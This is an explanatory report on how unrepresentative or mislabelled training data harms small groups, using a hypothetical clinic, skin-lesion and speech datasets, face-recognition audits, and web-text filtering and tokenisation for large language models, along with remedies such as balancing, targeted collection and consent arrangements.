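All the tests so far compare the model's answers with the recorded ones, so they can't detect a fault in the records. Chen and colleagues explicitly set this problem aside. The best-known example is an algorithm for predicting patients' health needs that Obermeyer and colleagues studied in 2019. It predicted the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for need. As *AI-driven quality enhancement of medical datasets* recounts, this systematically underestimated the needs of Black patients. The US health system spent less on them than on equally ill White patients, so even accurate predictions of cost understated their needs. More records of Black patients would have made the cost predictions more precise without correcting this error. The remedy was to predict something closer to illness.

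Label bias can also come from missed diagnoses. Suppose the clinic's 100 ill B patients are only the ones a doctor diagnosed, and another 25 were ill but recorded as "healthy". A model that reproduced the records perfectly would have a measured miss rate of 0% and a true miss rate of 20%. If the real model misses 40 of the 100 diagnosed patients and all 25 undiagnosed ones, its true miss rate is 65 out of 125, or 52%. With ten times as many patients and the same doctors, the records would contain 250 false "healthy" labels, and the learning curve would look normal.

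The only reliable way to find wrong labels is to check them against a better source, such as a biopsy, a later diagnosis or a panel of doctors who can't see the original label. The check has to include patients recorded as healthy as well as those recorded as ill, in both groups. If 25 of group B's 900 "healthy" patients are really ill, a random sample of 100 will contain about three of them on average, and about 5% of such samples will contain none. Checking the patients with the highest model scores first will probably find more errors, but those patients can't be used to estimate how common the errors are.

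### Checking the data for shortcuts

A model can use a shortcut only if the feature predicts the label and the model can detect the feature in the input. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, describe G-AUDIT, a tool that researchers at Johns Hopkins University built with the US Food and Drug Administration. It measures both conditions for every recorded attribute, such as age, sex or hospital. Utility is how much knowing the attribute reduces uncertainty about the label. Detectability is how well a separate network can identify the attribute from the image or text. Where the illness changes the image, the tool trains this network on ill and healthy patients separately, because otherwise the network could guess the attribute from the signs of illness.

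They applied G-AUDIT to ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 skin lesion images labelled malignant or benign.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

Image size is probably a proxy for the camera or the clinic, and the network could still detect it after all images were resized to the same dimensions. To estimate how much harm such an attribute could do, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial mark to the images that was as closely tied to the label as the real attribute. When they reversed this link in the test images, AUROC fell by about 0.2. That is a worst case, because the mark was completely detectable and such patterns rarely reverse entirely in real clinics.

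In The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*, Mathias Unberath, one of the researchers, gives an example of how this harms patients. If a cancer clinic's photos often contain a ruler and come from a particular camera, a model can learn to associate both with cancer, and it will then do badly on smartphone photos.

The tool can check only recorded attributes, and an expert has to decide whether a high-scoring attribute is a shortcut or a real medical sign. A utility of zero for skin colour means only that skin colour doesn't help predict the label in this dataset, which may still contain too little dark skin for a model to learn from.

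### When balancing fixes a shortcut

Suppose the clinic finds that its ward machine is a shortcut. Frail patients are more likely to have the illness, and they are also more likely to be scanned on the ward, where the machine leaves a mark on the image. With arrows for causes, the graph is

signs on the scan ← illness ← frailty → machine → mark on the scan

The clinic wants the model to use the signs of illness and ignore the mark. Joint balancing gives each patient with label y and machine z the weight P(y)P(z) / P(y, z), which makes the machine and the illness unrelated in the weighted data. If the ward machine scanned 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones, the weights are as follows.

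| Patients | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, ward machine | 4,500 | 0.2 | 900 |
| Ill, other machine | 500 | 8.2 | 4,100 |
| Healthy, ward machine | 4,500 | 1.8 | 8,100 |
| Healthy, other machine | 40,500 | 0.91 | 36,900 |

Now 10% of the patients on each machine are ill, so the mark no longer predicts illness. The same formula applied to illness and group would give every patient a weight of 1, because the illness is equally common in A and B, so it would not make up for the small number of patients in B.

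Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) show in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* that whether joint balancing works depends on the causal graph. They tested a graph like the clinic's using images of handwritten digits, with coloured noise at the top as the shortcut. Balancing raised accuracy on the worst-served group from 38% to 84%, measured on data in which the colour and the digit were unrelated. They then changed the graph in three ways.

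In one test, the input caused the label: the task was to predict from an Amazon review's text whether readers would find it helpful, with altered spellings of common words as the shortcut. Balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 9% to 40%, but it no longer produced the best possible model. Spelling was unrelated to the quality of the text before balancing, and selecting reviews by both helpfulness rating and spelling created a link between spelling and quality. This doesn't happen in the clinic's graph, because the illness causes the signs.

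In another test, the digit images had a second shortcut, a green cross in one corner. Balancing only the colour left worst-group accuracy at 56%. A clinic that balanced its data by machine but not by, say, hospital site could have the same problem.

Balancing failed completely when one feature depended on both the label and the shortcut, and worst-group accuracy was 0% in the digit version of this test. For example, a shadow might appear on the scans of all ill patients and of all healthy patients scanned on the ward machine. Even if the four combinations of illness and machine are equally common, two thirds of the patients with a shadow are ill. A model that flags every shadow is right for three quarters of all patients but wrong for every healthy patient scanned on the ward machine. For this case and for the reviews, Schrouff and colleagues recommend a training penalty that discourages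 scores from depending on the shortcut. They advise against balancing the reviews first.

### Choosing a remedy

The clinic should check the labels first, because every other test relies on them. More than one cause may be at work, so a partial improvement after one remedy is a reason to run the tests again.

| Symptom | Test | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records show less illness in B than other evidence suggests | Doctors re-diagnose a sample from each group without seeing the records | Label bias | Correct the labels or predict a better target |
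| B's scores are low, but the model ranks B patients well | AUROC for each group | Unsuitable threshold | Change the threshold |
| B's miss rate keeps falling as B patients are added | Learning curve with A's data fixed; bootstrap | Too few B examples (variance) | Collect or select more B data |
| B's miss rate is high even on training patients | Larger model, or more weight on B | Model or training favours A (bias) | Change the model or the training |
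| B's curve is flat and every model does equally badly | Two doctors read the same scans | Scans contain too little information (noise) | Add new measurements |
| Ill patients without a certain mark or machine are missed more often | Utility and detectability of each recorded attribute | Shortcut | Balance the data if the causal graph allows it; otherwise penalise the shortcut |
| B's miss rate is the same at any share of a fixed budget | Fine-tune with B's share from 0% to 100% | Something other than B's share | Check labels, noise and image quality before collecting more B data |

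## Collecting data from underrepresented people

If group B's miss rate is still falling as the clinic adds B patients to its training set, recruiting more of them will probably help. The clinic still has to work out how many to recruit and on what terms they might agree to take part.

### A small group's best share

The obvious plan is to give each group the same share of the data as it has of the population, which for group B is 2%. Rolf and colleagues show that this is usually too little, even if the clinic cares only about its average error. They start from the error law, in which one part of a group's error, σ_g² n_g^(−p), shrinks only with the group's own examples. If γ_g is the group's share of the population and the total number of examples is fixed, the allocation that minimises the average error is

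α_g = (γ_g σ_g²)^(1/(p+1)) / Σ (γ_h σ_h²)^(1/(p+1))

where the sum runs over all groups h.

The formula comes from comparing one extra patient in each group. An extra example from group g lowers the average error by roughly p γ_g σ_g² / n_g^(p+1), which is smaller when γ_g is small and larger when n_g is small. The clinic can lower the average error by replacing A patients with B patients until an extra patient from either group would lower it equally, and the formula gives that point. With the clinic's present records and the same σ for both groups, an extra B patient lowers the average error 7 times as much as an extra A patient at p = 0.5 and 49 times as much at p = 1.

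At p = 0.5, the two terms are 0.02^(2/3) = 0.074 and 0.98^(2/3) = 0.987, so B's best share is 0.074 / 1.061, or about 7%. At p = 1, it is 12.5%. In a sample of 50,000 patients, group B would have about 3,500 patients at p = 0.5 and 6,250 at p = 1, instead of 1,000.

The table shows how other splits of 50,000 patients would change the error at p = 0.5, compared with a 2% share. It includes only the part of the error that depends on a group's own examples.

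| B's share | B patients | Change for B | Change for A | Change in the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 3,500 | −47% | +3% | −3.5% |
| 18% | 9,000 | −67% | +9% | about 0 |
| 50% | 25,000 | −80% | +40% | +25% |

As group B's share rises from 2% to 18%, the average error hardly changes, while B's part of the error falls by two thirds. The clinic can therefore help group B a lot before the average gets worse, though an equal split would considerably increase group A's error.

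The same thing happens with a longer tail. If four equally difficult groups make up 68%, 30%, 1% and 1% of the population, their best shares of the data at p = 1 are about 52%, 35%, 6% and 6%. If the aim is instead to minimize the worst-served group's error, equally difficult groups should supply equal numbers of examples. *Pushing the Accuracy-Group Robustness Frontier with Introspective Self-play* (Liu, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2023) derives a rule for a weighted mix of the two aims. The rule has the same form as the formula above, with an extra factor that raises the share of groups that are small relative to how hard they are to learn.

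Group B may well be harder to learn. If its σ were twice A's, its best share at p = 0.5 would rise from 7% to 16%. *Performance of Artificial Intelligence Imaging Models in Detecting Dermatological Manifestations* (2021) gives a possible example. It compared a model trained on images of skin cancers in Fitzpatrick types 1 to 3 with one trained on the same number of images of types 4 and 5, and the second did worse. The paper suggests that skin disease varies more in appearance on darker skin, so a model needs more images of it. This is weak evidence because the study had few images.

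The formula also assumes the same exponent p for every group, but the exponents that Rolf and colleagues fitted to real data often differed between groups. Treating 7% as a target for a real clinic would be wrong, though the direction of the result is fairly reliable.

When the recommended share for a group is very high, Rolf and colleagues suggest asking why the group would need so much data, because the model may be using features that suit the majority.

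### What experiments on the split show

Rolf and colleagues varied one group's share of the training examples from 0% to 100% in each of the five datasets to which they had fitted the error law, keeping the total number of examples fixed. In the task of telling things that move by air from things that move by land, the average error rose sharply when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the pictures. In the skin lesion task, it rose sharply when patients aged 55 and over supplied less than 20% of the examples. Outside these ranges, the average error barely changed, although each group's own error changed considerably. The other three datasets were less sensitive to the group's share.

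They also compared collecting a better mix of data with correcting for a bad mix during training, either by giving the small group more weight or by minimising the worst group's loss. These corrections helped most when a group's share of the data was tiny, but they helped less than a good mix did. In the book review task, giving the small group more weight increased the error.

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, studied whether a training set needs equal numbers of examples from every group. They used two classes and an attribute with two values, such as the background in Waterbirds, which together define four groups. In a simplified mathematical model, they worked out the best linear classifier for each mixture of the groups and its average accuracy over the four. The balanced mixture reached 92.1%, and the best tenth of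 all mixtures reached at least 91.8%. They then trained networks on 343 mixtures for each of four datasets, which covered birds, cars, celebrity photos and online comments. In all four, many unbalanced mixtures did about as well as the balanced one, and some did better.

The simplified model suggests why. In that model, a mixture does harm when it turns the attribute into a shortcut, and group B's small share doesn't do this because the illness is equally common in both groups. But the model assumes enough data to find the best classifier, so a cell's rarity does no harm in itself. The model is therefore a good guide to shortcuts but a poor one to the effects of scarce data, for which the clinic needs the formula of Rolf and colleagues. The smallest cell in any of the 343 mixtures held about 1.6% of the data, eight times the share of ill B patients in the clinic's records.

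Pan and colleagues also derive a rule for which cell to add to next. Three numbers describe a mixture: the share of one class and, for each class, how often the attribute agrees with the label. The rule combines these with an estimate of how easily the network's features separate the classes and the attribute's values. It then calculates how a small change in each number would affect average accuracy. The collector shifts the mixture slightly in the direction that raises accuracy fastest, then recalculates.

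This direction differs most from moving towards balance when nearly all the examples belong to one class, as often happens in medical data. From three such starting points, the rule raised accuracy more than balancing did for the same number of added or removed examples. Pan and colleagues chose those points because their theory predicted a large difference there, so the usual gain is probably smaller. The rule is also designed to improve the average over the cells rather than the worst cell, and the calculation quickly becomes complicated as attributes are added.

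### Collecting in stages

The clinic doesn't know σ or p before it has some data, so it could collect a pilot sample, fit the error law and then choose the split. Rolf and colleagues tried this with 2,500 reviews from each of two book genres. They split each new sample to minimize the larger of the two predicted errors. On average this gave a lower worst-group error than either an equal split or the population's proportions, and it didn't raise the average error.

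The recommended splits for a new sample of 40,000 reviews varied widely between pilots, but they were much steadier for smaller samples. One genre's share stayed below about 4% for 5,000 reviews and below 14% for 20,000. It therefore makes sense to collect no more than a few times the size of the pilot, then refit the curves before deciding what to collect next.

Sometimes a clinic already has plenty of scans, but having experts diagnose them is expensive. In active learning, a model trained on a first labelled batch picks the unlabelled examples it is least certain about, experts label those, and the cycle repeats. The model should be uncertain about rare cases, so this should find them faster than random choice. However, ordinary training can leave a network confident about cases unlike any it has seen, because the network tends to discard features that don't help predict the label.

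Liu and colleagues therefore also train the network to predict whether an example comes from an underrepresented group, so it has to keep the features that distinguish such groups. They tested this on online comments and on US census records, where the tail consisted of women and non-white people with high incomes. After eight rounds, with about half the data labelled, their method had found 91% of the tail examples in the census records, compared with 48% for random selection. The final model's worst-group accuracy was 77.4% with their method and 65.9% with random selection.

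For the comments, their method found 91% of the tail examples, compared with 56%, but worst-group accuracy rose only from 49.0% to 50.6%. More tail examples don't always lead to a better model. Active learning also chooses only among records the clinic already has, so it can't find B patients who never come in.

### Faces after Gender Shades

Microsoft, IBM and Face++, the companies in the Gender Shades audit, all released new versions within about six months, and researchers repeated the audit in August 2018. The table gives the gap in error rate between the best-served and worst-served of the four groups formed by sex and skin shade.

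| Company | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Face++ | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| Microsoft | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |

Errors fell most for darker-skinned women, by 18 to 30 percentage points, and every company's overall error rate fell too. The test set has far more darker-skinned women than older test sets did, so the overall improvement would be smaller on those. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't covered, misclassified 31% and 23% of darker-skinned women and no lighter-skinned men.

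Microsoft and IBM attributed much of the improvement to better training data. But none of the companies published exactly what it had added, and they may have changed their training methods at the same time. The original paper also gave enough detail to rebuild the test, so some of the gain could be specific to those photos. The size of the gain depends on which answers are counted. IBM reported an error of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own copy of the test, counting only the answers in which its program was at least 99% confident, while the repeat audit found 17.0%.

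### Skin disease on dark skin

A much smaller collection gives clearer evidence because its makers described what they collected and how they used it. *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2022) describes the Diverse Dermatology Images set, which contains 656 photos from the records of Stanford's clinics. The researchers started with Black, Hispanic and Latino patients who had had a biopsy, a laboratory test of a skin sample. For each lesion on dark skin (types V and VI), they looked for one on light skin (types I and II) with the same diagnosis, from a patient of the same sex and similar age. This gave 207 images of dark skin, including 48 cancers, and 208 of light skin, including 49 cancers.

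They tested existing models that separate malignant from benign lesions, then fine-tuned the two whose parameters they had. The table shows AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Model | Light skin, before | Dark skin, before | Light skin, after | Dark skin, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| HAM 10000 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

Fine-tuning closed the gap in both models without harming results on light skin. Training methods designed to protect the worst-served group had failed to narrow DeepDerm's gap on its original data, which suggests that the missing images were the problem. But the improvement may not fully carry over to other clinics, because the fine-tuning and test images came from the same ones, and skin models often do worse elsewhere. The review *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* (2026) describes a model whose accuracy, averaged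 over the diagnoses, fell from 82.0% on a familiar test to 58.8% on more varied images. The gap remains across the field, and a meta-analysis from December 2025, *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, estimates it at 0.07 in AUROC.

The biopsies mattered as much as the choice of patients. Daneshjou and colleagues also asked three dermatologists to judge the photos by eye and took the majority opinion. For common diseases, the dermatologists recognised 93% of the cancers on light skin and 62% of those on dark skin. A model trained on photos labelled this way, as many are, would have learned that more than a third of these cancers on dark skin were harmless. One reason for the gap may be that doctors see few pictures of dark skin in training. An analysis cited in *Improving Skin Color Diversity in Cancer Detection* (2022) found that dark skin appears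 in only 4% to 18% of the images in several dermatology textbooks.

### Speech from disabled people

Speech recognition makes many more mistakes for people with conditions that affect speech, such as Parkinson's disease, cerebral palsy or ALS, a disease of the nerves that control the muscles. Between 2008 and 2023, the largest public English collection suited to training and testing on such speech held 22 hours of recordings from 16 speakers. The University of Illinois then started the Speech Accessibility Project to record volunteers on a larger scale. According to the project, about 2,000 people had taken part by September 2025.

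An early test used speech recordings from 253 people with Parkinson's. *Fine-Tuning Automatic Speech Recognition for People with Parkinson's* (Zheng, Phukon and Hasegawa-Johnson, 2024) reports a word error rate 27% lower than that of a model fine-tuned on 960 hours of ordinary read speech. The best model also learned to estimate how severe each speaker's impairment was, so the new recordings may not account for the whole improvement.

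*The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that the project then ran with 415 hours of speech from 524 people. The test used speakers and sentences that were new to the models. Whisper, OpenAI's public speech recogniser, got 17.8% of the words wrong without any fine-tuning, and the best team got 8.1% wrong. People with Parkinson's had supplied 73% of the training speech, but recognition improved more for speakers with ALS. Among the five best teams, the average error fell from 17.1% to 10.1% for Parkinson's and from 16.9% to 7.4% for ALS. The organisers suggest that this may be because the ALS speakers in the test varied less.

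In *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech*, Nguyen, Dinh and Phan (2026) describe a later entry to the project's second competition, for which they fine-tuned a public model on about 950 hours of speech from more than 1,100 speakers. Their best entry got 7.8% of characters wrong, compared with 15.3% for the official baseline. To see who benefited most, they sorted 124 new speakers by how badly Whisper transcribed their speech and measured their own model's errors on new sentences.

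| Whisper's error for the speaker | Speakers | Error before fine-tuning | Error after | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 37 | 2.4% | 1.9% | 20% |
| 5–15% | 38 | 5.6% | 4.0% | 27% |
| 15–30% | 23 | 17.0% | 10.9% | 36% |
| 30% or more | 26 | 51.9% | 30.6% | 41% |

Transcription improved most for the speakers with the most errors, but nearly a third of the characters in their transcripts were still wrong, which is probably too many for them to be usable.

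Nguyen and colleagues also found that the choice of sentences matters. Many volunteers read the same prompts, and for new speakers the fine-tuned model had an error of 2.6% on sentences that were in its training data and 6.4% on others. The sentences in the training data weren't easier, since the model had done worse on them than on the others before fine-tuning. A collector should therefore vary the prompts and keep some out of training for the test.

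### Consent and control

To widen the range of faces in training data, IBM built a dataset called Diversity in Faces from photos that people had posted on Flickr under Creative Commons licences. The copyright holder, usually the photographer, grants such a licence, and the people in the photos had no say in whether their faces could be used to train a recognition system.

Higher accuracy can harm the group it is meant to help. A program that recognises darker-skinned women more reliably should produce fewer false matches, but it also makes them easier to track. During the protests against racism in June 2020, IBM left the face recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft said they would hold back sales to the police. Rolf and colleagues warn that collecting data from a particular group can subject it to extra surveillance or bypass its consent. The clinic's B patients could get a better diagnosis,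 which makes asking for their data easier to justify. They would still be more likely to be identified than A patients, because an anonymous record is easier to trace when only 100 people fit the description.

Sony's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark, published in *Nature* in November 2025, shows that images of people from many countries can be collected with their informed consent. It contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories, who were paid and can withdraw their images. It is mainly a test set, and it averages about 24 people per country, which is too few to measure a model's error precisely in any one country.

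The Speech Accessibility Project collects training data on similar terms. Volunteers with cerebral palsy received $180 in gift cards for 600 recordings, according to Speech Technology's *The Speech Accessibility Project is Recruiting Adults with Cerebral Palsy*. The project removes identifying details and passes the data to its corporate sponsors and to others who sign an agreement, according to its *Frequently asked questions*. Its *FAQ on using our data* summarises the agreement. Users promise not to try to identify speakers and to delete a person's recordings if that person withdraws and the project tells them to, though deletion doesn't remove the recordings' influence from a model already trained on them.

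Strict privacy laws can also reduce how much data a project can collect. The project says it can't recruit in Illinois, Texas or Washington because of those states' laws, even though its university is in Illinois. Accents and dialects from these states are therefore likely to be rarer in the data.

Some communities want control over their data as well as individual consent. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, ran a campaign in 2018 in which volunteers recorded more than 300 hours of the Māori language in ten days. It used the recordings to build its own speech recognition and refused to hand them to outside companies. Under its licence, the organisation is a guardian of the data, and others can use the data only in ways that respect Māori values and return the benefits to Māori people. Large companies' products may work less well in Māori as a result, but Te Hiku Media accepted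 this to stop companies from selling the language back to its speakers.

### Generated examples

Since recruiting is slow and raises these questions, developers often try to make extra examples from the ones they have. The simplest method is oversampling, which repeats the rare examples until there are as many of them as common ones. If the clinic includes each of its 100 ill B patients 49 times, it has 4,900 training examples but still only 100 patients, and a large network can memorise them all.

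Pan and colleagues tried oversampling on an unbalanced version of Waterbirds. Repeating images until the four cells were equal in size left the average accuracy over the cells at 77% and lowered the worst cell's accuracy from 37.6% to 36.6%. Oversampling to the unbalanced mixture that their rule recommended, which needs less repetition, raised the worst cell's accuracy to 54.1%. Their figures for subsampling to balance contain a mistake, since the worst cell's accuracy (83.7%) can't be higher than the average over all cells (77.7%).

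An image generator learns from many images how a lesion, a skin tone or a camera angle affects a picture, and can then combine them in ways that are rare in the data. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence to Improve the Diversity of Dermatological Skin Color Pathology* (Rezk, Eltorki and El-Dakhakhni, 2022) sets out a plan to turn collections of mostly light skin into images of darker skin.

The best evidence for training on generated images as well as real ones comes from Ktena and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who tested this on tissue slides, chest X-rays and skin photos (*Nature Medicine*, 2024). The generated images made classifiers more accurate for underrepresented groups, especially on data from sources the models hadn't trained on. The review *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* (2026) is more cautious, citing evidence that image generators can themselves underrepresent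 darker skin and that some generated skin images are unreliable for diagnosis.

Both findings fit the error law. A generator can carry over features that group B shares with everyone else, such as the shape of a tumour, so the clinic may need to recruit fewer B patients. But it can add little about features specific to B, because it was trained on the same few B patients as the classifier. Inflammation, for example, looks red on light skin, but the redness is often much harder to see on dark skin. A generator that only darkens the surrounding skin in a photo of a light-skinned patient would produce redness that few dark-skinned patients have, and a model trained on such images could learn to look for the wrong sign.

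Generators also multiply mistakes in the labels. If 25 of the 900 B patients recorded as healthy are ill, a generator that imitates those records will draw signs of illness in nearly 3% of its "healthy" scans. Among 10,000 such scans, about 280 would show illness but be labeled healthy. A generator may also copy a real scan almost exactly, especially one that is unlike the others. Such a copy adds no information and could compromise the patient's privacy.

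The clinic can check whether a generator helps by training one model with the generated scans and another with the real B patients repeated equally often, then comparing their miss rates on real B patients. It has to keep those test patients out of the training data for both the generator and the classifier. Otherwise copies of the test scans could end up in the training set and make the generator look better than it is.

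## Selecting web data for large language, speech and image models

The clinic would probably fine-tune a pretrained model rather than train one from scratch, and so inherit another organisation's choices about data. Developers of large models collect data mainly by downloading a large part of the web and discarding most of it, rather than by recruiting people. Google engineers made C4, an English text collection, from a 2019 copy of the web and kept only about 11% of the English text they started with.

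A small group's share of the data can shrink at every step of this selection, and the losses multiply. Suppose three filters each keep 90% of the majority's pages and 60% of a small group's pages. Each filter cuts the small group's share by about a third, so after all three the share is about 30% of what it was, even though no single filter looks drastic.

### Who is on the web to begin with

C4 comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) located the servers for 175,000 randomly chosen C4 pages. Just over half were in the United States. India, Pakistan, Nigeria and the Philippines have the next largest English-speaking populations, but for every 10,000 American pages there were only 340 from India, 10 from the Philippines, 6 from Pakistan and 3 from Nigeria. These four countries' true shares are probably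 higher, because server location is a poor guide to authorship. A Nigerian newspaper, for example, may rent server space in Virginia.

Some developers start from pages that people recommend. OpenWebText, a public imitation of OpenAI's GPT-2 training data, contains pages that users of the discussion site Reddit linked to in posts with at least three upvotes. In 2016, 71% of Reddit's users were men. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) found that 1% of OpenWebText's 311,000 web domains supplied 75% of its documents, with British and American news sites at the top.

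### Sorting pages by language

Next, a program guesses each page's language. Errors here hurt rare languages most, for the same reason that a guessed group label worked badly for the clinic's group B. Suppose that 10,000 of a billion pages are in a small language, and that the program finds all of them but also wrongly assigns 0.1% of the other pages to that language. That adds a million wrong pages, so only about 1% of the pages collected for the language are really in it. When 51 volunteers who together spoke 70 languages checked five multilingual web collections, they found that the sets for at least 15 languages had no usable text.

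Language detectors can also discard English pages. C4 kept a page only if its detector gave English a probability of at least 0.99. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) tested ten common filters on 10.3 million websites that had an "about" page. The study inferred each owner's interests, occupation and country from that page, then applied the filters to another page from the same site. The language detectors tended to give lower scores to English pages from regions where English isn't the main language, partly because the filters assume that a page contains only one language. The study probably understates the problem, because it began with pages that one detector had already scored above 0.5 for English and so left out the English pages which that detector had rejected.

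### Quality filters

Developers then try to keep the text they consider good. For GPT-3, its 2020 language model, OpenAI trained a classifier to tell Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit from ordinary web pages, and gave higher-scoring pages a better chance of entering the training data. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt this classifier and used it to score 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers, which they could match to census data.

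Schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher, as did larger schools, but each effect was modest. With the other factors held equal, a school in an entirely rural county scored about 7 percentage points below one in an entirely urban county, and a school scored one point higher where local house prices were twice as high. Together, the factors explained only 14% of the variation in scores between schools.

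The subject of an article mattered much more. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points. If a group writes more about personal matters, a filter like this can reduce its share of the data without any information about who wrote a page. The scores also had little to do with accuracy, as articles from news outlets with good and bad records on facts scored about the same.

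Simple filtering rules also have uneven effects. The table gives results from Lucy and colleagues for the rules on length, repetition and symbols that DeepMind used for its model Gopher.

| Sites sorted by | Fewest pages removed | Most pages removed |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Law: 19% | Women's fashion: 47% |
| Owner's occupation | Counsellors: 16% | Jewellery designers: 42% |
| Region | Northern Europe: 26% | Eastern Asia: 31% |

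The gap between regions is much smaller than the gap between topics. Lucy and colleagues read a sample of pages from the heavily filtered topics and found many product lists whose original content was probably mostly pictures. Dropping those pages is reasonable for a text model, but the model then learns less about trades whose members mostly show their work in pictures.

### A list of banned words

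C4's makers also deleted every page that contained any word from a list of more than 400. According to Knowing Machines' *9 Ways To See A Dataset*, engineers at the photo agency Shutterstock had written the list to keep rude words out of search suggestions. Long pages were more likely to be deleted because they had more words that could match. The list removed 7.6% of the documents but 21% of the text, and the average deleted document was more than three times as long as the average document kept.

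Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 of the deleted documents by topic, and only 31% were in groups with mostly sexual content. Other groups covered medicine, law or politics. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were the most likely to be deleted. In a small sample of deleted pages, 22% of those that used the word "lesbian" and 36% of those that used "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Most of the sampled pages were offensive or sexual, but the list also removed pages about same-sex marriage and dating.

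They also estimated the dialect of each document with a statistical model trained on 60 million tweets.

| Estimated dialect | Removed by the word list | Share of C4 afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

Without the list, African American English would still have made up only about 0.11% of C4 (last column), which matters more than the 42% removal rate. Most of the shortage arose before the list was applied, or in the measurement, since a model trained on tweets may not recognise the dialect in edited web pages. The 42% may also be too high. Some words on the list are common in African American tweets, so the same word could cause a page to be both deleted and classified as African American English.

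### Pictures and their captions

Image models learn from pictures that web pages pair with text. To clean this data, developers often use CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a caption fits a picture, and keep the pairs with the highest scores. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) examines this filter on CommonPool, a large public collection of pairs. The filter was more likely to exclude data about LGBTQ+ identities and non-Western regions. Groups that were already underrepresented lost a larger share of their data than overrepresented groups did.

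CLIP was trained on web pictures with mostly English captions, so it probably gives low scores to things that were rare in its training data. A shortage in one model's training data can therefore carry over into the next model's. The collection's makers justified the filter mainly by showing that it improved accuracy on standard tests such as ImageNet. Those tests contain little from the excluded groups, so they couldn't measure the loss.

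### What newer collections do differently

These studies describe filters from 2019 to 2023. FineWeb2, a collection that Hugging Face described in a 2025 paper, covers more than 1,000 languages. Its filtering cutoffs are set separately for each language, using statistics from text in that language. A word-length limit that suits English would otherwise remove good pages in languages with long compound words.

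FineWeb2 also changed deduplication, the removal of duplicate pages. It used the number of copies of each page, together with a quality score, to decide how often the page should appear in training. The same year, Swiss public universities trained a model called Apertus on text from more than 1,800 languages, with about 40% of the data in languages other than English.

For many of the rarest languages, much of the remaining text in FineWeb2 is Bible translations and Wikipedia articles. Separate cutoffs for each language don't protect dialects, because language detectors usually label African American English and Nigerian English as English, so the English cutoffs apply to them. The companies with the strongest models publish little about their filters, so outsiders can't repeat the studies above on those filters.

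### The price of a sentence

Before training, a program called a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, short pieces that the model handles as units. It usually builds its vocabulary by starting from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merging the pair that occurs together most often in a sample of text. Common English words become single tokens. Words from a language with little text in the sample get few merges, so the tokeniser splits them into many tokens.

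In 2023, Petrov and colleagues compared translations of the same sentences and found that some languages needed up to 15 times as many tokens as others. Speakers of those languages pay more, because companies charge by the token. They also wait longer for answers and can fit less text into the model's input. Training is worse too, because a million tokens of text in those languages contain fewer sentences.

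Developers can fix much of this. When OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in 2024, it doubled the vocabulary to about 200,000 tokens and published token counts for one short text in 20 languages. The counts for four of those languages are below.

| Language | Older tokeniser | GPT-4o tokeniser | Relative to English, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 27 | 24 | 1.0 → 1.0 |
| Arabic | 53 | 26 | 2.0 → 1.1 |
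| Hindi | 90 | 31 | 3.3 → 1.3 |
| Gujarati | 145 | 33 | 5.4 → 1.4 |

OpenAI chose the text and languages for this comparison, and languages with less text on the web than Gujarati may have gained less. But a cost ratio of 1.4 between Gujarati and English is a much smaller problem than one of 5.4, and the change did not make English speakers worse off.

### How accuracy depends on frequency

A few studies have measured how much a topic's rarity in the training data matters. In 2023, Kandpal and colleagues took trivia questions and counted the training documents that mentioned both the question's subject and its answer. For a question about Dante's birthplace, they would count every document with both "Dante" and "Florence". BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents and more than 55% when there were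 around 10,000, a gain of about 10 points for every tenfold increase in documents.

Rare facts might also be harder for some reason other than their rarity, and a second experiment tested this. A smaller model was trained on C4 after the relevant documents for some of the questions had been deleted, and its accuracy on those questions fell. This is good evidence that the documents themselves matter, and it fits Feldman's argument that a model has to memorise rare cases to get them right.

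Udandarao and colleagues found the same pattern for images in 2024. They counted how often 4,029 concepts, such as kinds of bird or aircraft, appeared in five collections of images and captions, and tested 34 models on those concepts. Accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the count, so each equal gain in accuracy needed several times as many examples.

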